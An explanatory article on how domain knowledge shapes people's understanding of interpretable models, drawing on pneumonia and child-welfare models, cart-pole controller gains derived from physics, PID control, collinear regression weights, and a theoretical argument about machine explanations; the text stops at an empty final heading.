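# How domain knowledge shapes human understanding of interpretable models

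## What does it take to understand a simple model?

An interpretable model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose workings a person can understand by reading it. Researchers usually count small models as interpretable, such as a formula with a few terms, a short list of if–then rules or a small decision tree. Interest in them is greatest in medicine, criminal justice and finance, where people have to answer for decisions a model has influenced.

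A reader can follow every step of a small model's calculation and still learn very little from it if they don't know what the numbers measure. Such a reader lacks domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the part of the world the model describes, not of how models work.

### Basic terms

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a patient's age or the horsepower of a car. A feature label is the name people see for that feature. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, "top speed in km/h = 120 + 0.5 × horsepower" is a linear model with one feature. A decision tree is a series of tests that leads to an output, such as "if diastolic blood pressure is over 150, refer the patient; otherwise do not". Both kinds of model are simple if they are small enough to write out and follow by hand.

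Some models, called controllers or policies, map the measured state of a system to an action instead of a prediction. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the room is below 19 degrees. Each quantity that describes the system's state is called a state variable. The thermostat uses only one, the temperature of the room.

Much research on controllers uses a small test problem called cart-pole. Barto, Sutton and Anderson introduced it in 1983, according to *CartPole-v1*, study notes on notes.lukasl.dev. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. No motor drives the hinge, so the controller can keep the pole upright only by moving the cart. At every time step, the controller receives four numbers and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The ranges below come from *Cart Pole* in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of such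 test problems.

| State variable | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | Where the cart is on the track | −4.8 to 4.8 |
| Cart velocity | How fast the cart is moving, and in which direction | Unlimited |
| Pole angle | How far the pole leans from upright | About −24° to 24° |
| Pole angular velocity | How fast the pole is tipping, and in which direction | Unlimited |

An attempt ends well before the position and angle reach those limits. *Module Fehu_envs.Cartpole* documents an OCaml version in which the controller fails once the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre. The controller earns one point for each step before that, up to 500 steps.

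### One tree, printed twice

Consider an invented decision tree with two features, printed without real labels:

```
if x1 > 70:         output A
else if x2 = 1:     output C
else:               output B
```

Given x1 = 54 and x2 = 1, anyone who can read the notation arrives at C within seconds. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called such a model simulatable, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. Simulatability depends on size, but Lipton distinguished the size of the whole model from the work that one prediction requires, because a large tree may still have short paths from top to bottom. He concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a deep tree or a linear model with thousands of terms can be harder to follow than a compact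 neural network.

Here is the same tree with its labels:

```
if age in years > 70:           high risk of dying from pneumonia
else if patient has asthma:     low risk
else:                           medium risk
```

The labels don't change the arithmetic, but the reader can now also say what each part of the tree stands for. Lipton called this property decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He noted that each input must therefore be interpretable on its own, which rules out models with anonymous features. The unlabelled tree is not decomposable, however small it is.

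The labels also let readers see that the tree rates patients with asthma as safer than other patients of the same age group, which is odd because asthma is a disease of the airways. This pattern is borrowed from a real pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues (2015) described and Lipton recounts. In that model's data, patients with asthma were at lower risk because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had kept them alive.

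To see this, the reader has to judge whether the model is right about the world, which takes more than recognising the labels. The reader has to know something about asthma and, to explain the pattern, something about how hospitals treat it. Someone who recognises only the word "asthma" could paraphrase the tree fluently and find nothing wrong with it. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Broniatowski, 2021), gives the example of "hematocrit", a blood measurement in a pneumonia model of this kind. The term means hardly more than "x2" to a reader without medical training.

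A correct description of each part of a model can still mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk, with vaccination as one feature. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A plausible reason is that people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine, so vaccination partly stands in for frailty when no other feature does. Someone who knows what the feature means can therefore still misunderstand the model by reading the weight as the effect of the vaccine.

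People can in principle simulate a model without domain knowledge, but only user studies can show whether they do so equally well with and without familiar labels.

### What makes a feature interpretable

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that "models are only as interpretable as their features." It bases this on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. In the child-welfare project, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A linear model calculated the score from more than 400 features, all chosen by people and written in ordinary language. Even so, most of the confusion and distrust concerned the features, not the model or the style of explanation. The social workers were confused by wordings such as "role of child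 is sibling is FALSE", and they could not see why food aid to the family was relevant to a child's risk.

Zytek and colleagues concluded that the term "interpretable feature" is too coarse and divided it into separate properties. Many of their examples use an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes that the reader knows | "Horsepower", but not "x12" |
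| Human-worded | Phrased as the reader would naturally put it | "The child has no siblings", but not "child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that the reader can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the prediction | Horsepower, but not colour |
| Abstract concept | Combines measurements into an idea that experts use | "Participation" in an online course |
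| Trackable | Leads back to the raw data behind it | Average heart rate, shown with the original recording |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it from the raw data | "Total miles per year", but not the vaguer "yearly miles" |
| Predictive | Correlates with what the model predicts | Horsepower, and also x12 |
| Model-compatible | Has a format that the model accepts | "Colour is blue", coded as true or false |
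| Model-ready | Has the exact form that the developers used in training | Horsepower after rescaling |

"Simulatable" here describes a single feature, whereas Lipton's simulatability is a property of a whole model. A person may be able to run a model by hand without knowing how its input values were computed.

The car example shows that a feature can work very well in a model and still be of little use to a reader. The feature x12 is an arbitrary engineered quantity that predicts speed well, but it is not readable, understandable or meaningful. Everyone understands colour, but it has no evident connection with speed. Rescaled horsepower is meaningful but hard to reason about, because a driver would not recognise the rescaled figure. Better wording can fix only some of these defects. Whether a feature is understandable or meaningful depends on what the reader already knows.

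People can also be wrong about whether a feature is meaningful. One child-welfare expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the predicted risk, "which I can't imagine is protective." The expert may have caught an accident of the data or overlooked a real pattern in how agencies keep records. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that some features predict well for reasons that make no sense to anyone, and that some features that look relevant predict nothing.

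Their claim rests on experience with working systems, and it persuasively explains what went wrong in them, but it does not come from an experiment that kept a model fixed and varied its features. Measurements of feature interpretability were rare when they wrote. Of the 106 papers on interpretable features that they reviewed, only 30 defined or measured interpretability, and only one measured it with users, by having 35 people recalculate feature values from a formula.

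More recently, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) came close to keeping the model fixed in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*. They distinguish model interpretability, which concerns a model's structure, from variable interpretability, which concerns whether people can understand its variables. They used Swiss records of unemployed people to build small trees that assign each person to a training programme based on age, past earnings and whether the person holds a degree. To reduce differences in treatment by sex and nationality, they first converted each value into a rank within the person's own group. A split in the tree might then fall at 0.33, a third of the way up the ranking, instead of at an age in years.

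The resulting tree was as small as an ordinary one, but Bearth and colleagues classed it as not interpretable. They then translated the thresholds back into years and francs, separately for Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women, and classed the result as interpretable. The two versions make nearly the same assignments, and the expected time in work under both is 17.88 of the 31 months after the start of a programme.

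No caseworker or job-seeker judged these trees, so the verdicts follow from the definition alone. The definition may also be somewhat harsh, since "older than a third of Swiss women in the data" does mean something. Bearth and colleagues' translation gave the tree understandable variables but a more complicated structure. The restored tree needs extra splits for sex and nationality, and at some thresholds it sends a set percentage of people down one branch at random.

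### From a number to its meaning

Even when a number is well labelled, the reader still has to make sense of it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making, a person who reads a number stores it in several forms at once. The verbatim representation is the exact figure, and the gist is what the figure means to that person. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives the example of a farmer with 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. The verbatim memory of the three counts fades quickly, while a gist, such as the fact that the farmer has more cows than dogs, lasts longer.

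Gists differ in precision. A categorical gist separates some from none, and an ordinal gist separates more from less. Broniatowski, who applied the theory to machine learning, reports that people prefer to base decisions on the least precise representation that still distinguishes their options. They also form the different representations in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the exact figure, so a reader can know the exact number and still miss its meaning.

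Background knowledge helps people get the gist of a model's results. Broniatowski imagines programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless, with equal numbers of each in the data. One program is right 52.4% of the time, which a computer scientist reads as "essentially no accuracy" because a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Another is right 26.7% of the time, but it is far more useful because reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. A novice who compares the two percentages literally will prefer the first program.

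On this basis, Broniatowski separates two words that computer scientists often use interchangeably. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation states what the output means for the person who has to act on it. Simulating a tree yields an explanation but may yield no interpretation. There is some evidence that users experience the two differently. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) surveyed 43 people who had tried automated modelling tools. Answers about making sense of results and answers about how the results arose formed separate statistical factors. The sample was small, and the answers record what people felt they understood, not what they could do.

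Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, later tested performance by asking 205 online workers to judge whether a web link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign, using a tool that reports how the link has spread through social media. Such a tool might typically report that 52.37% of shares came from the most active tenth of accounts. Only someone who knows the usual share can tell that this figure is suspiciously high. All participants read how the tool calculates its figures. Half of them also read a short text on what the figures mean, for instance that spread across many platforms can be a sign of coordination and that most links score 1 or lower on that measure.

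Participants rated their agreement that a link was part of a campaign on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated a clearly coordinated link about one point above an uncoordinated one without the added text, and about two points above with it. The text did not help them tell the clear case from a borderline one, which fits the theory's emphasis on coarse distinctions. The group that did better also had more to read, including new information about typical values, so the gain cannot be credited to plainer phrasing alone. This hardly weakens the evidence for the role of domain knowledge, because knowing what is normal is a large part of knowing a domain.

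### Knowledge of models and knowledge of the domain

Broniatowski argues that people who call simple models inherently interpretable assume the reader already knows a good deal. This includes both the ability to make sense of linear models and rule lists and familiarity with terms such as "hematocrit". Many people have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez, et al., 2021) describes what a person knows along two dimensions: the type of knowledge and the context it belongs to. Formal knowledge is codified theory learned through long education, instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory and use tools, and personal knowledge comes from a person's own experience and values. The contexts are machine learning, the data domain, and the milieu, which is the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model. For example,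 the mathematics of training is formal knowledge of machine learning, and a nurse's memory of similar patients is personal knowledge of the data domain. For a model that scores loan applications, knowing how past housing policy shaped the data is knowledge of the milieu.

Applying the scheme to the pneumonia tree shows why a single scale from novice to expert does not work. A reader needs a little instrumental knowledge of machine learning to follow the branches, but objecting to the branch on asthma takes knowledge of the data domain, which a physician has and a data scientist may not. The physician is a novice on a scale of machine-learning skill but is more likely to find the error. Terms such as "end user" hide the same difference, since they cover both the doctor who acts on a prediction and the patient it concerns. A finding that "non-experts" could or could not understand a model is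 hard to use unless the study also reports what those people knew about the model's subject.

The framework classifies knowledge but does not measure how much each kind contributes to understanding. Knowledge from one of its contexts can also apply in another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which Cai and colleagues found that medical practitioners wanted a primer on AI. The practitioners nonetheless already expected a model's output to be imperfect, and could propose cases to test it on, because they had worked with other clinical technologies.

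## What does knowing the physics add to reading a controller's numbers?

A controller for cart-pole can be a single line with four numbers. A reader needs little knowledge to judge them, because one equation from a first course in mechanics describes how the pole moves. The reader can check every number by calculation, whereas readers of a pneumonia model have to rely on what they know about hospitals.

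### From the equation of motion to the gains

The controller in this example sets the cart's acceleration, u, to whatever value it computes, unlike the one in the Gymnasium benchmark. It uses the same four state variables as the benchmark: the cart's position x (in metres) and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ (in radians, each about 57 degrees) and angular velocity ω. Rightward is positive for all four.

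Two things change the pole's lean. Gravity pulls a leaning pole further over, and accelerating the cart swings the pole the other way, because the hinge moves out from under the pole's weight. For a pole of length l with its weight at the top, and gravity g:

```
l·θ'' = g·θ − u
```

Here θ'' is the pole's angular acceleration. Lundberg (2002), in *The Inverted Pendulum System*, derives the same equation from the exact one by assuming that the lean is small. The controller is a linear model of the four state variables, and engineers call its weights gains:

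```
u = k1·x + k2·v + k3·θ + k4·ω
```

To find out which gains keep the pole up, assume that every disturbance changes over time as e^(st) for some number s. Taking a rate of change then amounts to multiplying by s, so v = s·x, ω = s·θ and u = s²·x. The two equations become:

```
(l·s² − g)·θ = −s²·x
(s² − k2·s − k1)·x = (k4·s + k3)·θ
```

Eliminating x and θ and multiplying out leaves one polynomial in s:

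```
l·s⁴ + (k4 − k2·l)·s³ + (k3 − g − k1·l)·s² + k2·g·s + k1·g = 0
```

Its four solutions, or roots, describe how disturbances develop. A root with a positive real part means that some disturbance grows, and a root with a negative real part means that it dies away. The controller is stable only if all four real parts are negative. In that case the polynomial is a product of factors like (s + a) and (s² + b·s + c) in which a, b and c are positive, so all its coefficients must be positive too. From the last coefficient to the first, this gives:

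- k1 must be positive
- k2 must be positive
- k3 must be larger than g + k1·l
- k4 must be larger than k2·l

All four gains therefore have to be positive, but that alone doesn't guarantee stability. The full test is the Routh criterion, which Lundberg says Siebert's textbook applies to this system.

Suppose the pole is one metre long and the designer wants all four roots at −2, so that disturbances fade within a few seconds. The polynomial must then equal (s + 2)⁴, which is s⁴ + 8s³ + 24s² + 32s + 16. Matching the coefficients gives k1 = 16/9.8 ≈ 1.63, k2 = 32/9.8 ≈ 3.27, k3 = 24 + 9.8 + 1.63 ≈ 35.4 and k4 = 8 + 3.27 ≈ 11.3.

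### The same numbers with and without the physics

Without labels, the finished controller looks like this:

```
output = 1.63·x1 + 3.27·x2 + 35.4·x3 + 11.3·x4
```

Anyone who can multiply can simulate the formula. If x1 is 0.5, x3 is −0.05 and the others are zero, the output is 0.82 − 1.77 = −0.95. The reader can also see that raising any input raises the output, and that x3 has the largest weight. The formula doesn't show whether any of this is good or bad. The same is true of formulas built on features that a neural network has learned, which have no names to begin with.

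Once the numbers are labelled, readers can apply everyday intuition to them. The angle gain makes sense to most people who have balanced a broom on one hand. If the broom tips to the right, the hand has to move right to get back under it. The position gain looks like a mistake, because a cart one metre to the right of centre gets a push of 1.63 m/s² further to the right. A thermostat heats a cold room and cools a hot one, so a sensible reader would expect the controller to push the cart back towards the middle, and might change the gain to −1.63.

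That change would make the controller unstable, because the last coefficient of the polynomial would become negative and one root would move to about +0.37. If the cart starts to the right of centre, it first moves left, as the reader intended, but this tips the pole to the right. The controller then drives the cart right to catch the pole, and the cart keeps moving right, with its distance from the centre eventually doubling about every 1.9 seconds.

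A reader who knows the equation can see why the original sign is right. The cart can travel left without dropping the pole only if the pole leans left, and the way to tip the pole left is to move the cart right. Solving the equations for a cart that starts one metre right of centre, with the pole upright and everything still, gives this motion:

| Time (seconds) | Cart position (metres right of centre) | Pole |
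|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Upright |
| 0.4 | 1.03 | Leans 2.5° left |
| 1 | 0.89 | Leans 2.1° left |
| 2 | 0.41 | Leans 1.1° right |
| 4 | 0.04 | Leans 0.4° right |

The cart goes only about 3 centimetres the wrong way before it turns back. Later the pole leans right, which lets the cart slow down as it approaches the centre. Lundberg compares this to balancing a ruler on the hand, where the hand must first jerk left to move the ruler right.

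*Classical Dual-Inverted-Pendulum Control* (Lundberg and Roberge, 2003) describes the position term as an offset to the angle measurement that always leans the pole towards the centre of the track. With the gains above, the offset is k1/k3, or about 2.6 degrees for each metre the cart is from the centre. When the cart is one metre right of centre, the controller treats a pole leaning 2.6 degrees to the left as upright. Gravity then tips the pole further left, and the cart follows it back towards the centre.

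No other choice of gains would avoid the detour. Multiply the equation of motion by e^(−at), where a = √(g/l), and integrate both sides over all future time. If the cart and pole start at rest with the pole upright, and the pole never falls, the terms in θ cancel and leave:

```
∫ e^(−at)·(x(t) − x(0)) dt = 0
```

The cart's average displacement from its starting point is zero when early moments are given more weight than late ones, so a cart that ends up to the left must have spent some time to the right.

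Control engineers know many systems of this kind. *Nonminimum-phase zeros* (Hoagg and Bernstein, 2007) traces the initial growth of the error to a positive zero, a property of the system's equations. *Cerebellar-Inspired Learning Rule for Gain Adaptation of Feedback Controllers*, a 2017 paper on automatic tuning, reports that a standard learning rule failed on a simulated balancing robot, arriving at gains that controlled the robot's speed but not its lean. A rule that took the robot's dynamics into account learned to balance it. The standard rule, which had no model of the dynamics, therefore failed on the same kind of system that misleads readers who don't know the dynamics.

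Once a reader understands the labels, everyday knowledge is enough to make the position gain look wrong, as it was for the asthma branch in the pneumonia tree. Acting on that suspicion would have protected patients in the hospital, but changing the gain's sign crashes the cart. Readers need deeper knowledge to tell which suspicion is justified. Partial knowledge can therefore be worse than none, because a reader of the unlabelled formula has no reason to change the sign. We can't tell from the derivation how often real readers with partial knowledge would change it.

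### What the sizes of the gains mean

The gains have units, because each one converts a different quantity into an acceleration. Angular velocity is angle per second, so dividing k4 by k3 cancels the angle and leaves a time: 11.3/35.4 ≈ 0.32 seconds. The two terms for the pole can then be written together as

```
35.4·(θ + 0.32·ω)
```

The bracket is the angle the pole would reach in 0.32 seconds if it kept turning at its present rate. The 0.32 is the ratio of the rate's coefficient to the angle's, which Åström and Murray (2020) call the prediction time in their control textbook *Feedback Systems*. The two terms for the cart combine in the same way into 1.63·(x + 2·v), so the controller responds to the pole's predicted angle 0.32 seconds ahead and the cart's predicted position two seconds ahead.

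The equation of motion also explains why the shorter time is about a third of a second. An uncontrolled lean grows about 2.7-fold every √(l/g) seconds, which is also 0.32 seconds for a one-metre pole. A more forceful controller with all four roots at −4 has an angle gain of 132 instead of 35.4, but its prediction time is still 0.32 seconds. The designer can choose how hard the controller pushes, but the prediction time it needs depends largely on the pole. For the shorter of Lundberg and Roberge's two pendulums, which is 9.8 centimetres long, √(l/g) is 0.1 seconds. A reader who knows this can predict that a controller designed for a broom will need different gains for a pencil.

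Changing the unit of a feature changes its gain without changing the controller. If the angle is in degrees instead of radians, both pole gains shrink by a factor of about 57:

| Gain on | Angle in radians | Angle in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Cart velocity | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Pole angle | 35.4 | 0.62 |
| Pole angular velocity | 11.3 | 0.20 |

The gains in both columns produce the same acceleration in every situation, but a reader who takes the largest gain for the most important feature would pick the pole's angle from one column and the cart's velocity from the other. To compare two features fairly, the reader has to multiply each gain by a typical value of its feature. Half a metre of cart position contributes 0.8 m/s² and three degrees of lean contribute 1.9 m/s², whatever the units. Knowing what is typical again takes domain knowledge. Analysts often solve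 the problem by dividing each feature by its spread in the data, but then the reader no longer recognises the quantity, as Zytek and colleagues saw with rescaled horsepower.

### Published cart-pole controllers

Computers can find similar rules without the equation. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight methods of producing a cart-pole controller, all from the same 10,000 recorded steps of a simulation. These are two of the results, in the notation used above:

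```
Classical design:     38.8·θ + 10.1·ω + 2.8·x + 3.9·v
Genetic programming:  6.98·θ + 2·ω + x + 0.94·v
```

Genetic programming produces formulas by repeatedly combining and altering the most successful ones. The program tested its formulas on a neural network trained to simulate the cart and pole. Both controllers output a force rather than an acceleration, so their gains can't be compared directly with the ones derived earlier. All eight gains are still positive, including the two on position. The prediction times are 0.26 and 0.29 seconds.

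Hein and colleagues noticed the similar ratios themselves. They also said that position and velocity have much smaller gains than the pole's angle and angular velocity, but that comparison depends on the units. If the angle were measured in degrees, the learned rule's angle gain would be 0.12, well below its position gain of 1.

Knowing the physics helps little if the reader doesn't know which direction counts as positive. *A Quadratic Control Framework for Dynamic Systems* (2025) lists gains of −1.984 and −3.595 for the cart and 49.87 and 12.83 for the pole. The physics produces these signs if leftward lean counts as positive and the controller subtracts the weighted sum instead of adding it. Someone who had only memorised that all four gains must be positive would reject this controller. The prediction time of 0.26 seconds doesn't depend on either convention.

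The same work includes a version with a gentler control signal. Its position gain is about a seventh of the earlier value, while its angle gain drops by less than a quarter. A reader who knows the physics would expect this, since the cart can reach its destination slowly but the pole will fall if the controller doesn't correct its tilt quickly.

Decision trees can also control the cart. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained small trees and described one with four paths in words. If the pole leans left and is turning left, the cart moves left, which swings the pole back to the right. The reverse happens if the pole leans right and is turning right. If the pole leans one way and is turning the other, the cart moves in the direction of the lean.

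The derivation helps to find two gaps in this description. Taken literally, the description means that the cart always moves towards the lean, regardless of the angular velocity, but a linear controller that ignores angular velocity (k4 = 0) cannot be stable. Vos and Verwer call the two halves of the tree "almost equal", and the small differences their summary omits presumably make the angular velocity matter. Their description also never mentions the cart's position or velocity. In the linear controller, setting k1 and k2 to zero puts two roots at zero, so nothing brings a drifting cart back. A tree like this can still score well on the benchmark because an attempt lasts at most 500 steps. On a real track, the cart would probably reach the end eventually.

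Vos and Verwer also trained a tree with 29 leaves for a harder task in which the pole starts hanging below the cart. Its top splits divide the track at −0.897 and 0.912, and the rules for the two outer regions mirror each other, although nothing in the training required this. A reader who knows that the track and the effect of gravity are the same on the left and right can recognise the two sets of rules as one idea, and can attribute the difference between 0.897 and 0.912 to chance. One user study included questions about this kind of symmetry in cart-pole controllers.

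In the outer regions, the tree mostly sends the cart straight back towards the centre, as everyday intuition suggests. This does not contradict the positive position gain, which follows from an equation that holds only when the pole is near upright. A pole hanging below the cart cannot fall over, so the controller does not need to keep it balanced. The reader therefore needs to know both the physics and when it applies.

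### When one feature contains another

Sometimes the useful knowledge is simply how the features were calculated. Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *SMoSE*, built controllers from several linear rules, with a further linear model that selects one rule at each step. One of their test problems, Reacher, is a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. In one of its eight rules, the turning force on the second joint is roughly

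```
torque = −6.2·xT + 5.4·yT + 5.2·Δy
```

where xT and yT are the target's coordinates and Δy is the fingertip's y-coordinate minus the target's. Vincze and colleagues first read the terms one by one. The term with yT moves the joint towards the target's side of the y-axis, and the term with Δy moves the fingertip away from the target, so the two seem to work against each other.

The conflict disappears once the reader replaces Δy with yF − yT, where yF is the fingertip's own coordinate. The target's coordinate then appears twice, as 5.4·yT and −5.2·yT, and almost cancels out:

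```
torque ≈ −6.2·xT + 5.2·yF
```

Vincze and colleagues read the shorter rule as moving away from the target's x-coordinate and towards positive y. Their algebra is sound, but their reading is less certain because a torque turns a joint, and the fingertip's direction then depends on how the arm is bent. A positive torque therefore does not always move the fingertip towards positive y.

Vincze and colleagues also found rules that move the arm away from the target, and suggested that one of them "likely builds momentum" for other rules to use. In cart-pole, a calculation shows that moving away from the target first is necessary. The paper gives no such calculation for the arm, which has nothing to balance. The momentum explanation may be right, but the rule may instead be a flaw that the other rules make up for.

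### Controllers that engineers tune by meaning

Industry has long relied on controllers whose numbers have a fixed meaning. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller works on the error e, which is the desired value of some quantity minus its measured value:

```
u = kp·e + ki·(sum of e over time) + kd·(rate of change of e)
```

Åström and Murray describe the three terms as depending on the present error, past errors and anticipated future errors. They cite a 2002 survey by Desborough and Miller, which found that 97% of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills had this three-term structure.

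In one of Åström and Murray's examples, the controller raises the output of a slow process to a target of 1. With the proportional term alone, the output settles below the target, because the control signal would fall to zero if the error did. The shortfall is 1/(1 + kp), where kp is the gain, so it is 50% for a gain of 1, 33% for a gain of 2 and 17% for a gain of 5. Larger gains also make the output swing back and forth, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. Adding the integral term, which sums the error over time, removes the shortfall, because any lasting error would make the sum grow and push the output further. The derivative term damps the swings but amplifies noise from the sensor.

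An engineer who knows what each of a controller's numbers does can tell from a symptom which one to change. A lasting shortfall calls for more integral action, and a noisy control signal calls for less derivative action. How much to change the number still depends on the process, for example how slowly a boiler heats up and how noisy its thermometer is.

PID control also helps to explain why the position gain in cart-pole looks wrong. When a PID controller regulates temperature or speed, its proportional term pushes back against the error, as intuition expects. Hein and colleagues included a cart-pole controller made of two PID controllers, one for the pole's angle and one for the cart's position. They tuned it with a standard recipe based on trial runs, and the constants came out negative for both. Since the error is the desired value minus the measured one, a negative constant pushes an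 off-centre cart further out, so the trial runs led to the same sign as the equation.

The popularity of PID control is only weak evidence that people understand it, because they have other reasons to use it. A Technion lecture lists "intuitively clear interpretation" as one reason, alongside simple structure, easy implementation and long experience. People also don't always use what they could learn from a controller's numbers. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, cites a 1993 article by Ender which found that more than 30% of installed controllers were running in manual mode and about 25% of control loops still had their default settings.

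### When correlated features make weights unreadable

The cart-pole gains have a clear meaning because the equation of motion fixes their signs. When a computer fits weights to data instead, the data may not determine each weight separately. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can affect a linear model whose features all have a physical meaning.

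The main example is a model that predicts the temperature below which a material loses all electrical resistance. The data cover 21,263 materials and 81 features. One feature is the number of elements in the material, and the other 80 are ten summaries, such as the mean and the range, of each of eight properties of those elements. Trained on about 16,000 examples, the model explained 73.5% of the variation in this temperature among materials it had not seen. This was almost exactly as much as in the training data, so the model was not overfitting.

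The model's weights still made little physical sense. The mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass carry nearly the same information, and both correlate with the temperature in the same direction, but the model gave them weights of opposite sign. Someone reading the weights one at a time would conclude that heavier atoms both raise and lower the temperature.

A model with two features shows how this happens. Suppose that both features have been rescaled to the same spread, that their correlation with each other is r, and that their correlations with the outcome are R1 and R2. The best-fitting weights are

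```
w1 = (R1 − r·R2) / (1 − r²)
w2 = (R2 − r·R1) / (1 − r²)
```

If the features are uncorrelated (r = 0), each weight equals the feature's own correlation with the outcome. As r approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and magnifies any small difference between R1 and R2. With r = 0.99, R1 = 0.60 and R2 = 0.58, the weights are 1.30 and −0.70. If R1 and R2 swapped values in a new sample, the weights would swap too.

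Statisticians measure collinearity with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. They often treat values above 10 as a warning sign. In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of the atomic radius has a factor of around 10,000, so the other features predict about 99.99% of its variation. This feature also has one of the largest weights in the model. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the model to 500 random samples of 810 materials, many weights varied from sample to sample by at least their average size.

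A common remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. Applied to the two-feature example, it gives these results:

| Penalty | w1 | w2 | Sum of the weights | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0.59 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.59 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 35% |

The second weight changes sign, although the predictions hardly get worse. Sharma and colleagues found that the penalty also made the weights more stable in their real data. They warned that changing the size of the penalty can still drastically change the pattern of weights while accuracy stays almost the same, so we can't use accuracy to choose between interpretations of the weights.

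The sum of the two weights barely changes, so a reader who knows that the features are near-copies can treat them as one quantity and say that the outcome rises with it. Vincze and colleagues made sense of their rule in a similar way, by combining two overlapping features. Even with domain knowledge, a reader cannot interpret each weight separately, because the two features hardly differ in the data.

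Hein and colleagues built a physical cart-pole and gave their program 50 features, which were the last ten values of each state variable and of the action. The program produced a short control rule that includes the cart's position from seven steps earlier. Successive positions of a moving cart are almost identical, so the choice of seven steps over six or eight probably means very little.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that people who want to interpret the weights should select fewer features before fitting the model. They leave open which selection method is best for this purpose.

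## Can an explanation help a reader who knows nothing of the domain?

Many models are too large to read line by line, so researchers write programs that explain single predictions, often by highlighting the features that counted most. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that readers who lack domain knowledge mostly cannot use such explanations to learn from the model what matters in a task.

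### The world, the model and its errors

Their argument separates three things that a person might understand. Each is a function of the input X, for example the text of a news article:

- f(X) is the correct answer, such as the article's real topic.
- g(X) is the model's prediction.
- z(X) is 1 if the prediction is wrong, so that g(X) differs from f(X), and 0 if it is right.

Researchers measure a person's understanding by comparing the person's answers with these functions. Asking people to guess what the model will predict tests their understanding of g, which Lipton calls simulatability. Asking them to make the final decision tests their understanding of f, and asking them whether to trust a prediction tests their understanding of z. Chen and colleagues sorted the measures from 32 published papers this way and knew of no quantitative measure of understanding that didn't fit one of the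 three categories.

In some tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, people already know the right answer because human judgement defines it. Chen and colleagues call these emulation tasks. In discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know the answer and hope the model will help. Chen and colleagues' argument matters most for these tasks.

### An alien reads the word "basketball"

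Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article as sports, and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, but not what makes an article a sports article or whether the model is right about this one. Suppose one article reports on a match and another on a basketball club's unpaid taxes. The model could give both the same label, with the same word highlighted. A human reader would notice the difference, but the alien would have no reason to treat the two labels differently.

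Two theorems state this in general terms:

- If readers don't see the prediction, an explanation derived from g alone can improve their understanding of g.
- If readers do see the prediction, such an explanation cannot improve their understanding of f or z any further, unless they bring task intuitions.

In the proof, the explanation depends only on g and X. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation programs, both fit a simpler model to the outputs of g. The explanation would therefore be the same whatever the correct answer was, so it adds no information about that answer beyond what g and X provide. As a result, a person without task intuitions cannot beat the model in a discovery task, and does best by accepting every prediction.

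The alien can still learn about the world from the model. If someone tells it that the model is right 95% of the time, the alien can infer that articles containing "basketball" are usually about sports, and can sort new articles without the model. It has then learned something true about f, but it will also copy the model's mistakes.

The proof also assumes that g contains nothing that could improve on its own prediction. This is reasonable for the predicted label, but it leaves out how certain the model is. Suppose a model labels two patients "high risk", one with a score of 51% and the other with a score of 99%. If the scores match how often such patients fall ill, the first label has a 49% chance of being wrong and the second a 1% chance. A reader with no medical knowledge then knows which label is less reliable, although accepting both is still the best choice. But the model alone doesn't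 show whether its scores match real outcomes, so someone must have compared the two.

### Readers who know everything

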